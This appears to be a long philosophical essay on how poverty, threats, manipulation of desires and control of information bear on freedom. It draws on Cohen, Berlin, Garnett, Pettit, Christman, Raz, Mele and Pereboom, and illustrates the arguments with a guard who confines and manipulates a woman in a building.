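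Cohen compares money with a system of tickets. In a society without money, the state might give each person tickets that list what she may do, such as plough this field or go to that opera, and send armed men to stop her doing anything else. These tickets would determine how free she is. A woman with no ticket for Glasgow, for example, wouldn't be free to go there. Cohen thinks that a sum of money works like a very general ticket, which permits its owner to do any of a huge number of things. He adds in a note that an airline stops a passenger without a ticket just as the state stops a passenger without a passport, so it would be odd to say that only the second was unfree to board.

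The argument is powerful because it doesn't require an unusual test for constraints. The conductor who puts the woman off the train is outside her body, acts on purpose, and is both morally and causally responsible for stopping her. He meets even the strictest of the tests, Berlin's requirement of deliberate interference. Poverty is therefore very different from a broken leg. It makes no difference if the woman stays at home because she knows what would happen, since someone would still stop her if she tried to travel.

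Rich people are freer than poor people to have a sweater, even though, as Cohen agrees, nobody is free to take one without paying. A rich person can pay for the sweater, so the rule leaves her free to have it, while a poor person can't have it at all. A shop may refuse to sell to someone with money, or might give the sweater to someone without it, but Cohen replies that these exceptions are rare in a normal economy. The possibility that a train company might offer the woman a free ride doesn't much improve her prospects of getting to Glasgow.

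Defenders of property also answer that the shop owns the sweater and has every right to stop her. They might say that only wrongful interference takes away freedom, but then a prisoner who deserved his sentence would lose none. Cohen thinks it obvious that a police officer who arrests a trespasser makes him unfree, whether or not the arrest is justified. This doesn't show that property is bad, but its defenders have to defend the unfreedom that comes with it rather than deny that it exists.

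Berlin's hotel example sounds right because he describes the poor man as free to *rent* a room. Renting a room means paying for it, and nobody stops the man from paying. He just has no money. But if we ask whether he is free to sleep in the room, which is what a tired man wants, Cohen's answer is clearly better, because the staff will remove him if he gets into the bed.

Cohen's argument works less well for some services than he suggests. Suppose that the woman who is ill can't afford a doctor. She stays ill because the doctor doesn't treat her, not because someone would make her leave the surgery if she went in. In cases like this, a lack of money looks like a lack of help. To call it a lack of freedom, one would have to show that someone owes her the help, as on Miller's test, or that someone is stopping her from getting it elsewhere. Cohen's argument works best for things that already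 exist and that other people are guarding, such as seats on trains, sweaters and hotel beds, which include much of what the poor go without.

### Your money or your life

Unlike handcuffs and train conductors, threats don't make an action impossible, which makes them harder to classify. When a mugger says "your money or your life", his victim can hand over her wallet or refuse and take the consequences.

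Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, begins by distinguishing how much a person is free to do from whether she acts freely when she does it. Someone who hands over her wallet under threat is free to hand it over, in the sense that nothing prevents her, but she doesn't do so freely. A theory of freedom should address how the two are related. It would be strange for a theory to count a person as substantially free if he acted under coercion all day, as an enslaved person might.

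Steiner applies the pure negative view strictly and concludes that the mugger's threat takes away none of the victim's freedom. The threat makes refusal much less attractive but not impossible. How attractive refusal is depends on what the victim wants, and Steiner doesn't think a person's freedom depends on what she wants. If she refuses and the mugger kills her, she will lose a great many freedoms at that point. Steiner says the same about offers, which also make one choice more attractive without making the other impossible.

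The view that threats don't reduce freedom is consistent, but its consequences are hard to accept. Most laws work by threatening punishment, so on this view, a law against criticising the government takes no freedom from the people who obey it.

Ian Carter and Kramer try to avoid this result while keeping the pure negative view. They point out that being free to do each of two things doesn't make a person free to do both. In Garnett's example, someone may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but if the park and the beach are far apart in opposite directions, he isn't free to go to both. Similarly, the victim of a threat can still keep her wallet or stay alive, but she can no longer do both.

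Suppose, for example, that the woman meets a mugger on her way home, and he means what he says. She can keep her wallet or hand it over. For the evening, she can walk in the park, call on a friend or cook at home, none of which costs anything. That makes five single acts. Before she met the mugger, she could have combined either choice about the wallet with any of the three evening plans, which made six combinations. The next table shows how the threat affects these combinations.

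| | Keep the wallet | Hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Walk in the park | Lost | Still possible |
| Call on a friend | Lost | Still possible |
| Cook at home | Lost | Still possible |

After the threat, she can still do any of the five acts taken singly. She can keep the wallet if she is willing to die for it, and she can walk in the park if she gives it up. But she has only three of her six combinations left. (She can now also keep the wallet and get killed, but that is an end to her evening rather than a plan for it.)

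The number of combinations she loses depends on the threat, as it should. If the mugger only threatens to break her leg, she could still keep her wallet and cook at home sitting down, so she loses two combinations instead of three. Offers add combinations. If a stranger offers her a theatre ticket in exchange for the wallet, she gains the combination of giving up the wallet and going to the theatre. Counting combinations therefore distinguishes threats from offers, which is an advantage over Steiner's view that they are alike.

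The particular numbers depend on how we divide up her acts. If we divided the walk in the park into a walk to the pond and a walk to the bandstand, she would go from eight combinations to four. Theorists of freedom disagree about how to divide up a person's acts and whether to give the important ones more weight. But however we divide them in this example, the mugger leaves her with fewer combinations.

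### Empty threats

The count went down because the mugger would have killed her. Suppose instead he is bluffing and would run away if she refused. Then she could keep her wallet and still carry out any of her three plans. All six combinations remain open to her, so on Carter's and Kramer's account he has taken no freedom from her, even though she hands over the wallet in terror.

In Garnett's more elaborate version of this case, A puts a chip in B's heart that will kill B instantly if A presses a button, and uses the threat to make B obey A's every whim. After five years the chip breaks, but nobody notices, and B goes on shining A's shoes for another five years. Counting combinations gives the right result for the first five years, since B can't disobey A and then do anything else. In the sixth year, all those combinations are possible again, because B could refuse to shine the shoes and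 walk out unharmed. If only prevention takes away freedom, then the fault in the chip liberated B completely. Garnett finds this implausible, because B is exactly as subject to A's will as before.

One might answer that B's ignorance is an obstacle. Kramer thinks ignorance can make people unfree, for example if they don't know the code to a combination lock. But on his account, how much freedom ignorance takes away depends on how likely a person would be to overcome it by trying, and B would only have to disobey once to find out. That would take enormous courage, but courage is a matter of motivation, and on the pure negative view a person's motivation can't affect what she is free to do. Saying that B is no longer coerced once the chip breaks doesn't help much either because, as Garnett replies, we would then need another word for what B goes on suffering.

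Garnett thinks a person is free only if other people don't prevent her from doing a wide range of things and she isn't acting under coercion. He doesn't deny that the broken chip matters, because it gives B real opportunities even if B never finds out about them.

Carter and Kramer could accept that B is free. If someone told B the truth in the tenth year, B might well say "so I was free to go all along", which would support their view. But it would also be natural for B to say "A took ten years of my freedom", and nobody would correct this to five. If we want to say both things, we need something like Garnett's two conditions. Someone who accepts only the first condition can still say that A wronged B for ten years, but he has to treat the last five as a different kind of wrong, although A did the same thing every day throughout the ten years.

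### Hindrances that impose another's will

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit holds theories of freedom to two standards. A theory mustn't change the subject by ignoring what we ordinarily take for granted about freedom, and it should explain why freedom is important. The tests for the source of a constraint mostly do well by the first standard but badly by the second, as the farmer's questions about the boulder show.

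Pettit's *Freedom as non-domination* (2013), the opening chapter of *On the People's Terms*, divides hindrances to choice into two kinds, which he calls invaders and vitiators. Invaders impose another person's will on a choice, for example by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. Vitiators only reduce a person's capacity to choose among the options. Illness, bad weather, lack of resources and obstacles that other people create unintentionally are usually vitiators. Both kinds make a choice less free, but only invaders put it under someone else's control.

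This describes the four evenings better than a plain yes or no. The handcuffs impose the guard's will on the woman. The landslide, the accidental locking-up and the untreated illness each reduce what she can do, but nobody decides for her that she will stay. This account avoids the awkward implication of Berlin's and Hayek's view that she was perfectly free on those three evenings. It also avoids treating being handcuffed as the same kind of thing as being snowed in, as those who equate freedom with power do.

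It also helps with the harder examples. In Kramer's locked room, the man outside subjects one person to his will and traps the other only incidentally, but neither is free to leave. Day's secretary has good reason to be angrier with the boss who meant to lock her in, but that doesn't imply that the forgetful boss left her liberty intact. With the broken chip, A's will controls what B does for all ten years, so the invasion continues even after the prevention has stopped. Counting combinations can't show this, because it measures how much B can do, not who decides what B does.

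Pettit's distinction is less helpful when the other person doesn't care. Suppose that at midnight the guard remembers that the woman is still in the building. If he decides to leave her there to teach her a lesson, then from midnight he is imposing his will on her, though she has no less power than she had at eleven. If instead he doesn't care whether she stays and just can't be bothered to get out of bed, it isn't clear that he is imposing anything on her. On Hindriks's view the guard's motive makes little difference, because he is responsible for leaving her there, and his indifference is as disrespectful as ill will.

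## How can changing what a person wants make them less free?

Suppose the guard has worked on the woman for weeks, until she wants to stay in the building for good. He no longer needs to lock her in, so he unlocks all four doors and throws away the keys. Nobody would stop her if she walked out. She has every option she had before she met him, yet he seems to control her more than when he handcuffed her to the radiator. What has she lost?

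### The contented slave

In an older version of the puzzle, the obstacles stay in place and the person's desires change. If freedom means doing what one wants, a person can become freer either by removing an obstacle or by no longer wanting what it blocks. A slave who wants nothing that her master forbids is never obstructed by him. By this definition she is perfectly free, and much freer than another slave in the same house who longs to escape.

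Some philosophers have accepted this conclusion. The Stoic Epictetus, who was born a slave, taught that people become free by wanting only what is in their own control. Berlin calls this a retreat to "the inner citadel". A tyrant's threat of prison or loss of property won't move a man who has trained himself not to care about either. Berlin compares this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires it. He grants that self-denial can bring serenity and strength, but he doesn't see how it makes anyone freer. A man who locks himself indoors to escape an enemy may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but he isn't freer than if he had beaten the enemy. If giving up wants made people freer, they would be freest with no wants at all, and Berlin concludes that this process logically ends in suicide.

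The usual remedy, as with the man in Locke's locked room, is to count obstacles to anything a person might want to do. Berlin adopted it himself in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), which includes his lecture. The contented slave's chains stop her from doing many things she might come to want to do, so she is unfree even if she doesn't mind being chained.

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, objects that people might want almost anything, so nobody could list everything that restrains them. The books on his shelf don't normally restrain him, but they would if they blocked his only escape from a fire. This makes it hard to measure a person's total freedom. But we don't need totals to see that the slave is unfree. If the master removes her chains and changes nothing else, she can do everything she could before and much more.

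Counting possible wants has a more serious problem. It makes the slave's contentment irrelevant by making everyone's actual wants irrelevant, so what the guard did to the woman makes no difference to her freedom, because every door she might want to use is open. Berlin still thinks that a "hidden persuader" destroys political freedom, and he comes closest to giving a reason when he discusses Immanuel Kant. If people create their own values, then anyone who manipulates them treats them as objects without wills of their own, which degrades them even if it is for their benefit. This explains well why the guard wronged the woman, but it doesn't show that she has lost any negative freedom, because it doesn't concern what she is able to do.

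### Losing autonomy without losing freedom

Defenders of the pure negative view, such as Steiner, Carter and Kramer, can say that the guard has taken away the woman's autonomy but not her freedom, because freedom depends on what she can do and autonomy on how she decides what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself doesn't guarantee a greater range of options. A prisoner who has thought hard about his values and lives by them in his cell has a good deal of autonomy but very little freedom. If that is possible, it should also be possible to have a good deal of freedom but very little autonomy, as the woman seems to.

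This view is less callous than it sounds, because people who manipulate others usually take away some of their options as well. If the guard is still ready to grab the woman at the door, Kramer counts her as unfree to leave. If he has talked her into giving up her flat, she can't go home to it. He might also have made her so afraid of doorways that her legs would fail if she went near one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that negative theorists can accept that there are internal constraints on freedom, and a fear that makes leaving impossible could count as one. Most tyrants keep police even when their propaganda is effective. So if the pure negative view overlooks any loss of freedom, it does so only when the victim could leave, has somewhere to go, and would meet no resistance.

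Even then, it is useful to know that the doors are open, because it means the woman needs a friend to talk to her rather than a locksmith, and the friend won't have to fight the guard to get her out.

Carter also has a moral reason for ignoring internal constraints when we assess people's freedom. According to the encyclopedia, on one interpretation, respecting people means viewing them from the outside and taking their choices at face value, so a liberal may ignore these constraints on purpose. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Carter starts from the fact that people's ability to reason varies greatly. If officials graded citizens on this ability, it would be hard to justify treating them all as equals. He therefore thinks that once someone has a basic minimum of these capacities, respect requires us not to ask how much more she has.

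That is a good reason for officials not to examine the woman's mind. But we can find out what happened to her by examining the guard's conduct, without assessing her reasoning. If he kept a diary of his methods, it might show that he set out to make her want to stay. Carter could accept this but reply that the diary proves the guard did wrong without proving that she lost any freedom. His argument about respect wouldn't support that reply, because reading the guard's diary doesn't disrespect her.

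The pure negative view also has an awkward result. Suppose the guard conditions a hundred residents until none of them wants to leave, and only then removes the locks. On this view, he has made all of them freer. Its defenders can consistently add that he has destroyed the residents' autonomy and that the exchange was terrible for them. But if the guard claimed to have freed the residents, the view's defenders would have to agree, even while condemning what he did.

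### Sour grapes

Berlin calls the retreat to the inner citadel a sublime form of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the same fable. The book is about adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink, without a person noticing, to fit what she can get. Elster distinguishes them from wants that someone changes deliberately, as a Stoic does.

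Elster also proposes a test. If a person wants to do something, and knows she is free to do it and free not to, then necessity can't have shaped her want. The contented slave fails this test because she isn't free to leave, so her contentment may be sour grapes. The woman passes because she knows the doors are open, so she isn't making the best of being locked in. Elster allows that a want can pass the test and still have another disreputable cause, and the guard's influence is presumably one.

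But the test covers only the woman's present situation. Suppose the guard had kept the doors locked for ten years, said nothing to her, and unlocked them after she had resigned herself to staying. She would now pass the test, although she wants to stay only because she once had no choice. To distinguish her from someone who simply likes the building, we have to know how she came to want to stay.

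Christman's theory of positive freedom focuses on how people come to have their desires. He imagines a woman whose culture has fiercely taught her that wives should be humble and subservient, however unhappy it makes them. She moves to a place full of opportunities for women but turns them all down to stay with an abusive husband, who tells her she can leave whenever she likes. Nothing restrains her except her own desires. According to Christman, defenders of positive liberty call her unfree because she formed those desires through a process that didn't let her consider reasonable alternatives as her values developed.

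Earlier theories of autonomy asked whether a person identifies with the desires she has now. That can't help this wife, since she does identify with hers. Christman's account asks about the past instead. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four conditions hold:

1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She didn't resist this process when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
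3. Her lack of resistance didn't come from something that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress. (She may have chosen to expose herself to such a thing, but then she must have made that choice with a clear head.)
4. Her reflection and the desires that result from it are minimally rational, which means that they contain no obvious inconsistency.

Christman includes the third condition partly to avoid an infinite regress. If a desire were autonomous only when the person had chosen it, we would have to ask whether the desire behind that choice was autonomous, and so on. He requires only that at some level nothing was impairing the person's judgement.

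Christman then uses the account to define a restraint as a barrier to desires that a person formed autonomously. If a slave's chains made her stop wanting to leave, they still restrain the desire for free movement that she would otherwise have had, so losing that desire hasn't made her any freer. But if a Tibetan monk has meditated in one room for years and will never want to go out, he thinks that chaining the door shut doesn't affect the monk's freedom.

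This can't be right. Like Locke's contented man, the monk isn't free to leave, because he couldn't get out even if a fire gave him reason to. Richard Arneson, to whom Christman is replying, also denies that the contented slave is freer than the miserable one, even if she got rid of her desires by reflecting on them. Christman would do better to keep his conditions for autonomous desires but drop the claim that only such desires determine what counts as a restraint. The monk would then count as having lost a freedom, though he doesn't miss it, and the woman whom the guard has manipulated could still be unfree for a different reason.

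### Everyone's values come from somewhere

The guard could reply that the woman's old wish to go home also had outside causes she didn't choose, such as her parents, her schooling and the town where she grew up. He could say that he has done to her in a few weeks what other people did over twenty years. If having desires that come from outside makes a person unfree, then nobody has ever been free. Otherwise, we need another reason to think it matters that her new desires came from him.

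Christman thinks a person can be autonomous without having chosen her upbringing, as long as she would accept the way it shaped her if she understood it. If a woman looks back on her childhood, finds that her parents encouraged her to ask questions, and doesn't object to having become who she is in this way, her basic traits are her own. But another woman isn't autonomous with respect to the traits her teachers gave her if they used methods she would never have wanted anyone to use on her, or if her conditioning prevents her from thinking clearly about it. Christman admits that his model assumes an adult whose childhood wasn't manipulative, which he calls highly artificial, but he thinks we can also use the model to judge ways of bringing up children.

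Whether changing what a person wants makes them less free depends on how the change came about. Christman says the man's autonomy depends on his attitude to how he came to be in love, not on whom he ends up loving. The guard therefore can't defend himself by showing that life in the building is pleasant. He would have to show that the woman wouldn't have resisted his methods if she had understood them.

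A thorough enough guard might be able to show that. Suppose he taught her to want to stay, and also to believe that the people who know us best should shape us. He then gives her his diary. She reads all of it with a clear head, finds no contradiction in her beliefs, and approves of everything he did. She seems to meet all four conditions. Christman could reply that the belief itself inhibits her reflection. But unlike a drug, which might stop her from reflecting, the belief gives her the wrong standards to reflect by, and we couldn't say why they are wrong without already knowing which standards are really hers.

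Before the guard began, the woman would have been horrified by the diary. That alone doesn't show that the guard made her less free, because plenty of people would once have resisted changes that they later made for good reasons. A bigot who knew that he would come to like his foreign neighbours might have moved house to prevent it, yet his friendships with them are still his own.

Asking about each day separately doesn't help either, because the guard can go slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with tactics such as charm, guilt and exaggeration, which are ordinary enough that someone might accept a little of them at a time. Each morning the woman might be willing to put up with that day's conversation, even though she would have fled if she had seen where the conversations were leading.

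He might also change something other than her desires. If he made her timid, for example, she might still want to leave but never do it. Replying to Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) that he had been wrong to focus only on desires, since a person can also be autonomous or not with respect to her values and character traits.

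The perfect brainwasher shows that Christman's test fails as a complete definition, but the test works much better as a way of recognising ordinary manipulation. Most manipulators have to hide what they are doing from their victims, and most people who read such a diary would be furious. But when somebody does approve of what a manipulator did to her, her approval can't settle whether she is free.

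### Under another person's will

Christman's account also treats some very different cases alike. A tired man who would rather stay awake and work has a desire to sleep that he doesn't accept, so Christman says this desire isn't autonomous. But nobody has wronged the man or taken anything from him. He and the woman both have a desire they would have resisted if they could, but only the woman has hers because someone else wanted her to have it.

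Joseph Raz develops this difference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He says coercion reduces a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them unchanged but perverts how she makes decisions and forms goals. Both subject one person's will to another's. For Raz, an autonomous life requires independence from both, as well as adequate options and the mental abilities to choose among them. So the guard subjects the woman to his will both when he locks the doors and when he changes what she wants, but only locking the doors takes away options.

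This gives a better answer to the guard's defence than Christman's does. The guard says that he only did what the woman's upbringing had already done. But her parents and teachers, if they were decent, didn't fix on one thing they wanted her to do and then build the desires that would make her do it. He did. If he had wanted her to leave by the south door every morning at six, she would now want that. The objection to him is that her desires follow his, and this remains true even if he has taught her to approve of it. (Where this kind of control ends and ordinary persuasion begins is much disputed.)

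Raz calls manipulation an invasion of autonomy, so a defender of the pure negative view can agree with almost all of this. Showing that the woman has also lost freedom takes a further argument, which Garnett (2015) offers in *Freedom and Indoctrination*. He describes a kind of freedom he calls "social autonomy", which is roughly not being subject to other people's wills, and argues that we need this concept to understand what is wrong with indoctrination.

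His example of the chip in B's heart suggests why one might agree. If B is still unfree in the five years after the chip breaks, then a person can be unfree because of someone else's will even when no option is closed. B hates shining shoes, while the woman is happy to stay, but suppose A conditioned B to love the work. If being happy to stay makes the woman free, then A would have freed B by doing this. As with the contented slave, a change of desire would have taken the place of an escape. Anyone who thinks the slave's contentment doesn't make her free has reason to think that B's new love of the work doesn't make B free either.

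Carter and Kramer can resist this at the first step by insisting that B was free from the moment the chip broke. So the dispute over whether manipulation takes away freedom or only autonomy depends largely on whether one counts B as free. People who think that freedom concerns only what others prevent will say that the woman is free but has lost her autonomy. People who think that living at another's command is a kind of unfreedom, even when the command has no force behind it, have no good reason to make an exception for commands that the victim has come to enjoy. This second position seems more plausible, because it doesn't imply that the guard takes away less freedom if he replaces locks with conditioning. But accepting it means giving up the idea that counting a person's options is enough to show how free she is.

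It also has an unexpected implication for Christman's subservient wife. Perhaps nobody planned her upbringing, and her parents passed on customs they had never thought to question. Elster points out that oppressed people can become resigned to their position without their rulers causing it, even if the rulers benefit. Then she is not under any particular person's will, unless her husband uses her submissiveness to get his way. Her upbringing seems more like the landslide than the handcuffs, because nobody imposed it on her as part of a plan. It has still left her less able to choose, and that may be a worse misfortune than anything the guard could arrange.

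The guard's death would raise another difficulty. If he died the day after he finished changing what the woman wanted, she would no longer be subject to anyone, yet she would still want to stay. It would be odd to say that his death freed her. If he had left the doors locked, they would have kept her there after his death, as he had decided, and the desire he gave her seems to do the same. But people also keep desires that they got from manipulative parents or lovers, and after thirty years it can be hard to say whose desires they are. By then, Christman's question of whether she would accept how she came by the desire seems more relevant than whose will produced it.

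### Manipulation in the free will debate

Philosophers who study free will use cases like this to answer a different question, which is whether people can be free and responsible if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists say people can, as long as their minds work in the right way. Opponents imagine someone who secretly gives a person exactly the kind of mind that compatibilists require. McKenna (2012) finds this pattern in all such arguments. If the victim seems unfree, compatibilists have to explain how she differs from anyone else whose character was shaped by earlier causes.

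Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), involves two philosophers. Ann works very hard because she has come, through her own reflection, to value philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values like Ann's while she sleeps. When Beth wakes up, she examines her new values and endorses them wholeheartedly. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since their minds are now alike in every way that seems relevant, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values.

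Derk Pereboom argues that such differences don't matter for responsibility, using four cases in which a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly control how he reasons. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him strictly as a child. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom sees no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. So if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the last.

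According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compatibilists must either resist the intuition that victims of such manipulation aren't free or find a relevant difference between manipulation and an ordinary history. McKenna defends compatibilists who, like Harry Frankfurt, think a person's history doesn't matter. On their view, Beth would be as responsible for her actions as Ann is for hers.

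Someone controls Plum in Pereboom's first case, and no one does in the last. To test whether this difference affects responsibility, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, and Plum still seems not to be responsible. This may show that blame doesn't depend on whether someone is in control, but it matters less to political freedom, where many people already distinguish a door that a guard has locked from one that a landslide has blocked. Someone who agreed with Pereboom that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything could still demand that the neuroscientists leave Plum alone.

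In a 2025 paper, Mele considers imaginary adults who have just come into existence. If they can be responsible for their first actions, then responsibility requires only the absence of a bad history, not a good one. The same may be true of freedom. It would then be enough that no one had tampered with the woman's values. She wouldn't have to show that she had built them herself, which nobody could do.

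### Judging other people's desires

Saying that the guard's victim isn't free comes closer to justifying the kind of coercion that Berlin feared positive freedom would excuse. If her wish to stay isn't really hers, her friends may feel entitled to ignore it and force her out through the north door.

Christman thinks that only some theories of positive freedom are open to this danger. A theory might require free people to have consistent beliefs and desires, good evidence for their beliefs, or the right values. Requiring consistency would give a tyrant little excuse to interfere, Christman argues, because an outsider would have to know the structure of someone's beliefs better than she does. Requiring evidence would allow some interference, but mostly of a kind that liberals already accept. Even John Stuart Mill would stop a man who was about to step onto a bridge without knowing it was unsafe.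 Only the third requirement would let a ruler override people because their values are mistaken, and Christman rejects it.

Christman points out that we don't wait for moral philosophers to agree before deciding whether someone acted freely. A confirmed egoist may have terrible values, but his actions are free if nobody has manipulated or deceived him. Christman's account is therefore neutral about the content of desires. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a Muslim woman who follows her community's fundamentalist teachings. She is positively free if she considered reasonable alternatives and chose to conform, but positively unfree if others indoctrinated her. Either way, forcing her to live differently wouldn't make her freer.

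This is a good answer to a ruler who wants to impose the correct way of life, but it is less effective against one who claims to be an expert on how people's desires arise. Outsiders may be poor judges of whether the woman's beliefs are consistent, but they can easily know more than she does about her history, as the guard's diary shows. A government could therefore avoid judging the content of people's desires and still dismiss the ones it disliked as products of indoctrination. The encyclopedia also notes that a state might tax people to pay for "public enlightenment", which would respect Christman's neutrality but might still take money they would rather have spent in other ways.

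But even if the woman's desire to stay isn't her own, that doesn't by itself entitle anyone else to act against it. Carrying her outside wouldn't restore her wish to leave, and it would subject her to her friends' will as well as the guard's. Her friends can show her the diary and let her think about it somewhere the guard can't reach her. If she reads it and still wants to stay, they might say, perhaps correctly, that he has damaged her ability to reflect. But they would be tempted to say so even if it were false, because only that claim could justify carrying her out.

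## How can controlling what a person knows make them less free?

The guard needed weeks to change what the woman wanted, but he can lie to her in a few seconds. He tells her that the north door is locked, and she believes him, so she leaves by the east door and walks the long way round to her bus stop. She wants what she wanted before, and the north door would have opened if she had pushed it. Did she have the option of leaving by the north door?

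One answer is that she did, because what the guard said had no effect on the door. The other is that she didn't, because she couldn't knowingly choose the north door. She might have pushed it in anger or leaned on it by accident, but she couldn't sensibly have planned to go home through a door she thought was locked.

### The safe

Suppose the guard has put her bus pass in a safe, and the combination is three numbers from 0 to 99. She is strong enough to turn the dial, so she could physically make the movements that would open the safe. But there are a million combinations. If each attempt takes ten seconds, trying all of them would take about 116 days without sleep, and her bus leaves in twenty minutes. In that time she can make 120 attempts, which gives her about one chance in 8,300 of opening the safe.

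*Power* (Weatherson, 2024) uses a similar example. Someone who doesn't know a phone's passcode can still type the right digits. If he learns the code, he can make the same movements as before, but now he can unlock the phone as a rational action rather than by a lucky guess.

Power requires this second kind of ability, since it means being able to bring about what one wants through one's own actions. If the woman guessed the right numbers on her first try, she would get her bus pass, but her desire for it would not have affected which numbers she picked. She would have more power if she knew the first two numbers, because she could try the remaining hundred combinations in under seventeen minutes and catch her bus.

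She would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe, but she would succeed if she tried to leave by the north door. In that sense, the lie leaves her with the option of leaving that way. But it takes away her power to use that option, because when she wants to get home, she will now go to the wrong door.

How much power she loses depends on how far she trusts the guard and how much trouble it would be to check. Suppose she would lose two minutes by walking to the north door if it is locked, and save ten if it is open. If *p* is the chance she gives it of being open, she should try it when 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is more than one in six. The guard can therefore keep her from trying the door by getting *p* below one in six, without making her certain that it is locked. But if a fire blocked the other three exits, she would try the north door however small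 she thought the chance was, and it would open. A lock would still keep her in, so a lie is usually a weaker obstacle than a lock.

### Removed, replaced or misrepresented

Pettit counts the lie as a loss of freedom without claiming that the door is shut. On his account, one person can hinder another's choice in three ways. The guard removes an option if he locks the north door. He replaces an option if he attaches a penalty to it, because leaving and being beaten for it is a different option from simply leaving, to anyone who minds being beaten. He misrepresents an option if he misleads the woman about whether it is available or what it is like.

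Pettit thinks it is natural to say that making someone misunderstand her options reduces her freedom, and that a theory which ignores this makes freedom less important than it is. His opponents don't share this intuition, so it can't settle much by itself. His better reason is that deception gives one person control over another. If the guard wants the woman to use the east door, he can lock the other three, threaten to beat her if she uses them, or tell her that they are locked. If any of these works, she leaves by the east door because he wanted her to. Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, quotes Pettit's description of choosing under deception as "forming your will in the dark". However carefully the woman compares the exits, she is relying on the guard's description of them.

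Pettit doesn't treat all ignorance as an invasion. If the woman doesn't know about a fifth exit because the architect forgot to put it on the plan, she lacks information just as she might lack health or money. He thinks a society should try to make up for such a lack, because someone who isn't capable of taking an option isn't even a candidate for being free to take it.

Defenders of the pure negative view could look for combinations of acts that the lie has taken from the woman, as Carter and Kramer do with threats, but such combinations are hard to find. She can still leave by the north door and catch her bus, or call on a friend. The only thing she can't do is leave by that door already knowing that it is open, and whether that matters to her freedom is the point in dispute. Kramer's way of counting ignorance as an obstacle doesn't help much either, since she would overcome her ignorance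 by pushing the door once.

Max Harms takes the opposite view, that a false belief can block a person the way a physical obstacle can. To test this, suppose the guard puts a prisoner in a room and covers its unlocked door with wallpaper. The wallpaper would tear easily, so it is hardly a physical obstacle. It keeps her in only because she thinks there is only wall behind it. She tries everything she can think of to get out, fails, and stays for ten years. It would be very odd to say that she was free to leave all that time.

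The wallpaper also shows that the lie is more like the safe than it first seemed. If the woman tried to leave by the north door, she would succeed. But she is trying to get home by the quickest way, and she fails because of what the guard told her. Harms's comparison seems right about her, though a false belief is an obstacle she might get past by accident.

### Five ways to control information

The guard can also keep her from the north door by changing what she believes about it, or whether she is able to consider it. In each row of the table, the door is open when she wants to leave, so he never removes an option.

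| | What the guard does | What she believes about the north door | Can she consider using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | He tells her that it is locked. | Something false, because of what he said | Yes, but she rejects it |
| Misleading with true statements | He tells her that a man got stuck behind it this morning, but not that someone has since repaired it. | Something false, because of what he said | Yes, but she rejects it |
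| Withholding | The door was locked until noon. He knows that it is open now and says nothing. | Something false, which she believed already | Yes, but she rejects it |
| Flooding | The door was locked until noon. He announces that it is open on page 212 of a 400-page bulletin. | Something false, unless she reads that far | Only after a long search |
| Steering attention | He talks to her about the new café by the east door until she is outside. | The truth | Yes, but it doesn't cross her mind |

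A lie can also make someone believe in an option that doesn't exist. Sætra and Mills (2022), in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, compare deceit to a concealed trap door, because the victim acts on a mistaken view of what is in front of him. Their example is a dating app that sells premium subscriptions by falsely promising better access to attractive members. The subscriber also loses the chance to spend that money on something else.

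Misleading someone with true statements has the same effect on her as lying. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk begin with Shakespeare's Iago, who wants Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Iago takes a handkerchief that Othello once gave her and plants it among another man's things for Othello to find. The handkerchief is real, and Othello draws the false conclusion himself. They suggest that Iago could now do the same with suggestive messages on Desdemona's social media account, or by influencing what Othello sees online. The woman in the building could check the guard's story about the man who got stuck and find that it was true. In this respect a misleading truth is worse than a lie, because the more carefully she checks it, the more likely she is to trust the guard.

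Withholding information is harder to classify, because the guard didn't give the woman her false belief. Harms imagines a robot that shares a floor with a person and never moves. The robot may be in the person's way, but it arguably isn't manipulating them, since they would be no worse off if its body were there with nothing controlling it. Harms treats silence in conversation as equivalent to the robot's stillness. This is plausible for a passer-by who happens to know about the door. But if the guard's job is to call out when a door reopens, he knowingly misleads the woman by staying silent, because she will take his silence to mean that the north door is still locked.

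Withholding enough information for long enough can stop someone from considering an option at all. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* gives the example of a person who grows up in an insular religious community, where the leaders restrict what people may learn and define their roles narrowly. By adulthood she may have the money to leave, and nobody would stop her. Even if she believes nothing false about life outside, she may never have thought of it as something she could choose. In that respect she is less free than someone who wants to leave a room but thinks the door is locked, since that person can at least ask for the key.

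Flooding works because reading takes time. At two minutes a page, the woman would need about seven hours to reach the announcement on page 212. Capasso points out that a manipulator can work without falsehoods, using correct arguments or an abundance of information. The guard can even prove that he told her. But he has still constrained her, because she would have to read for hours to find out that she can use the door.

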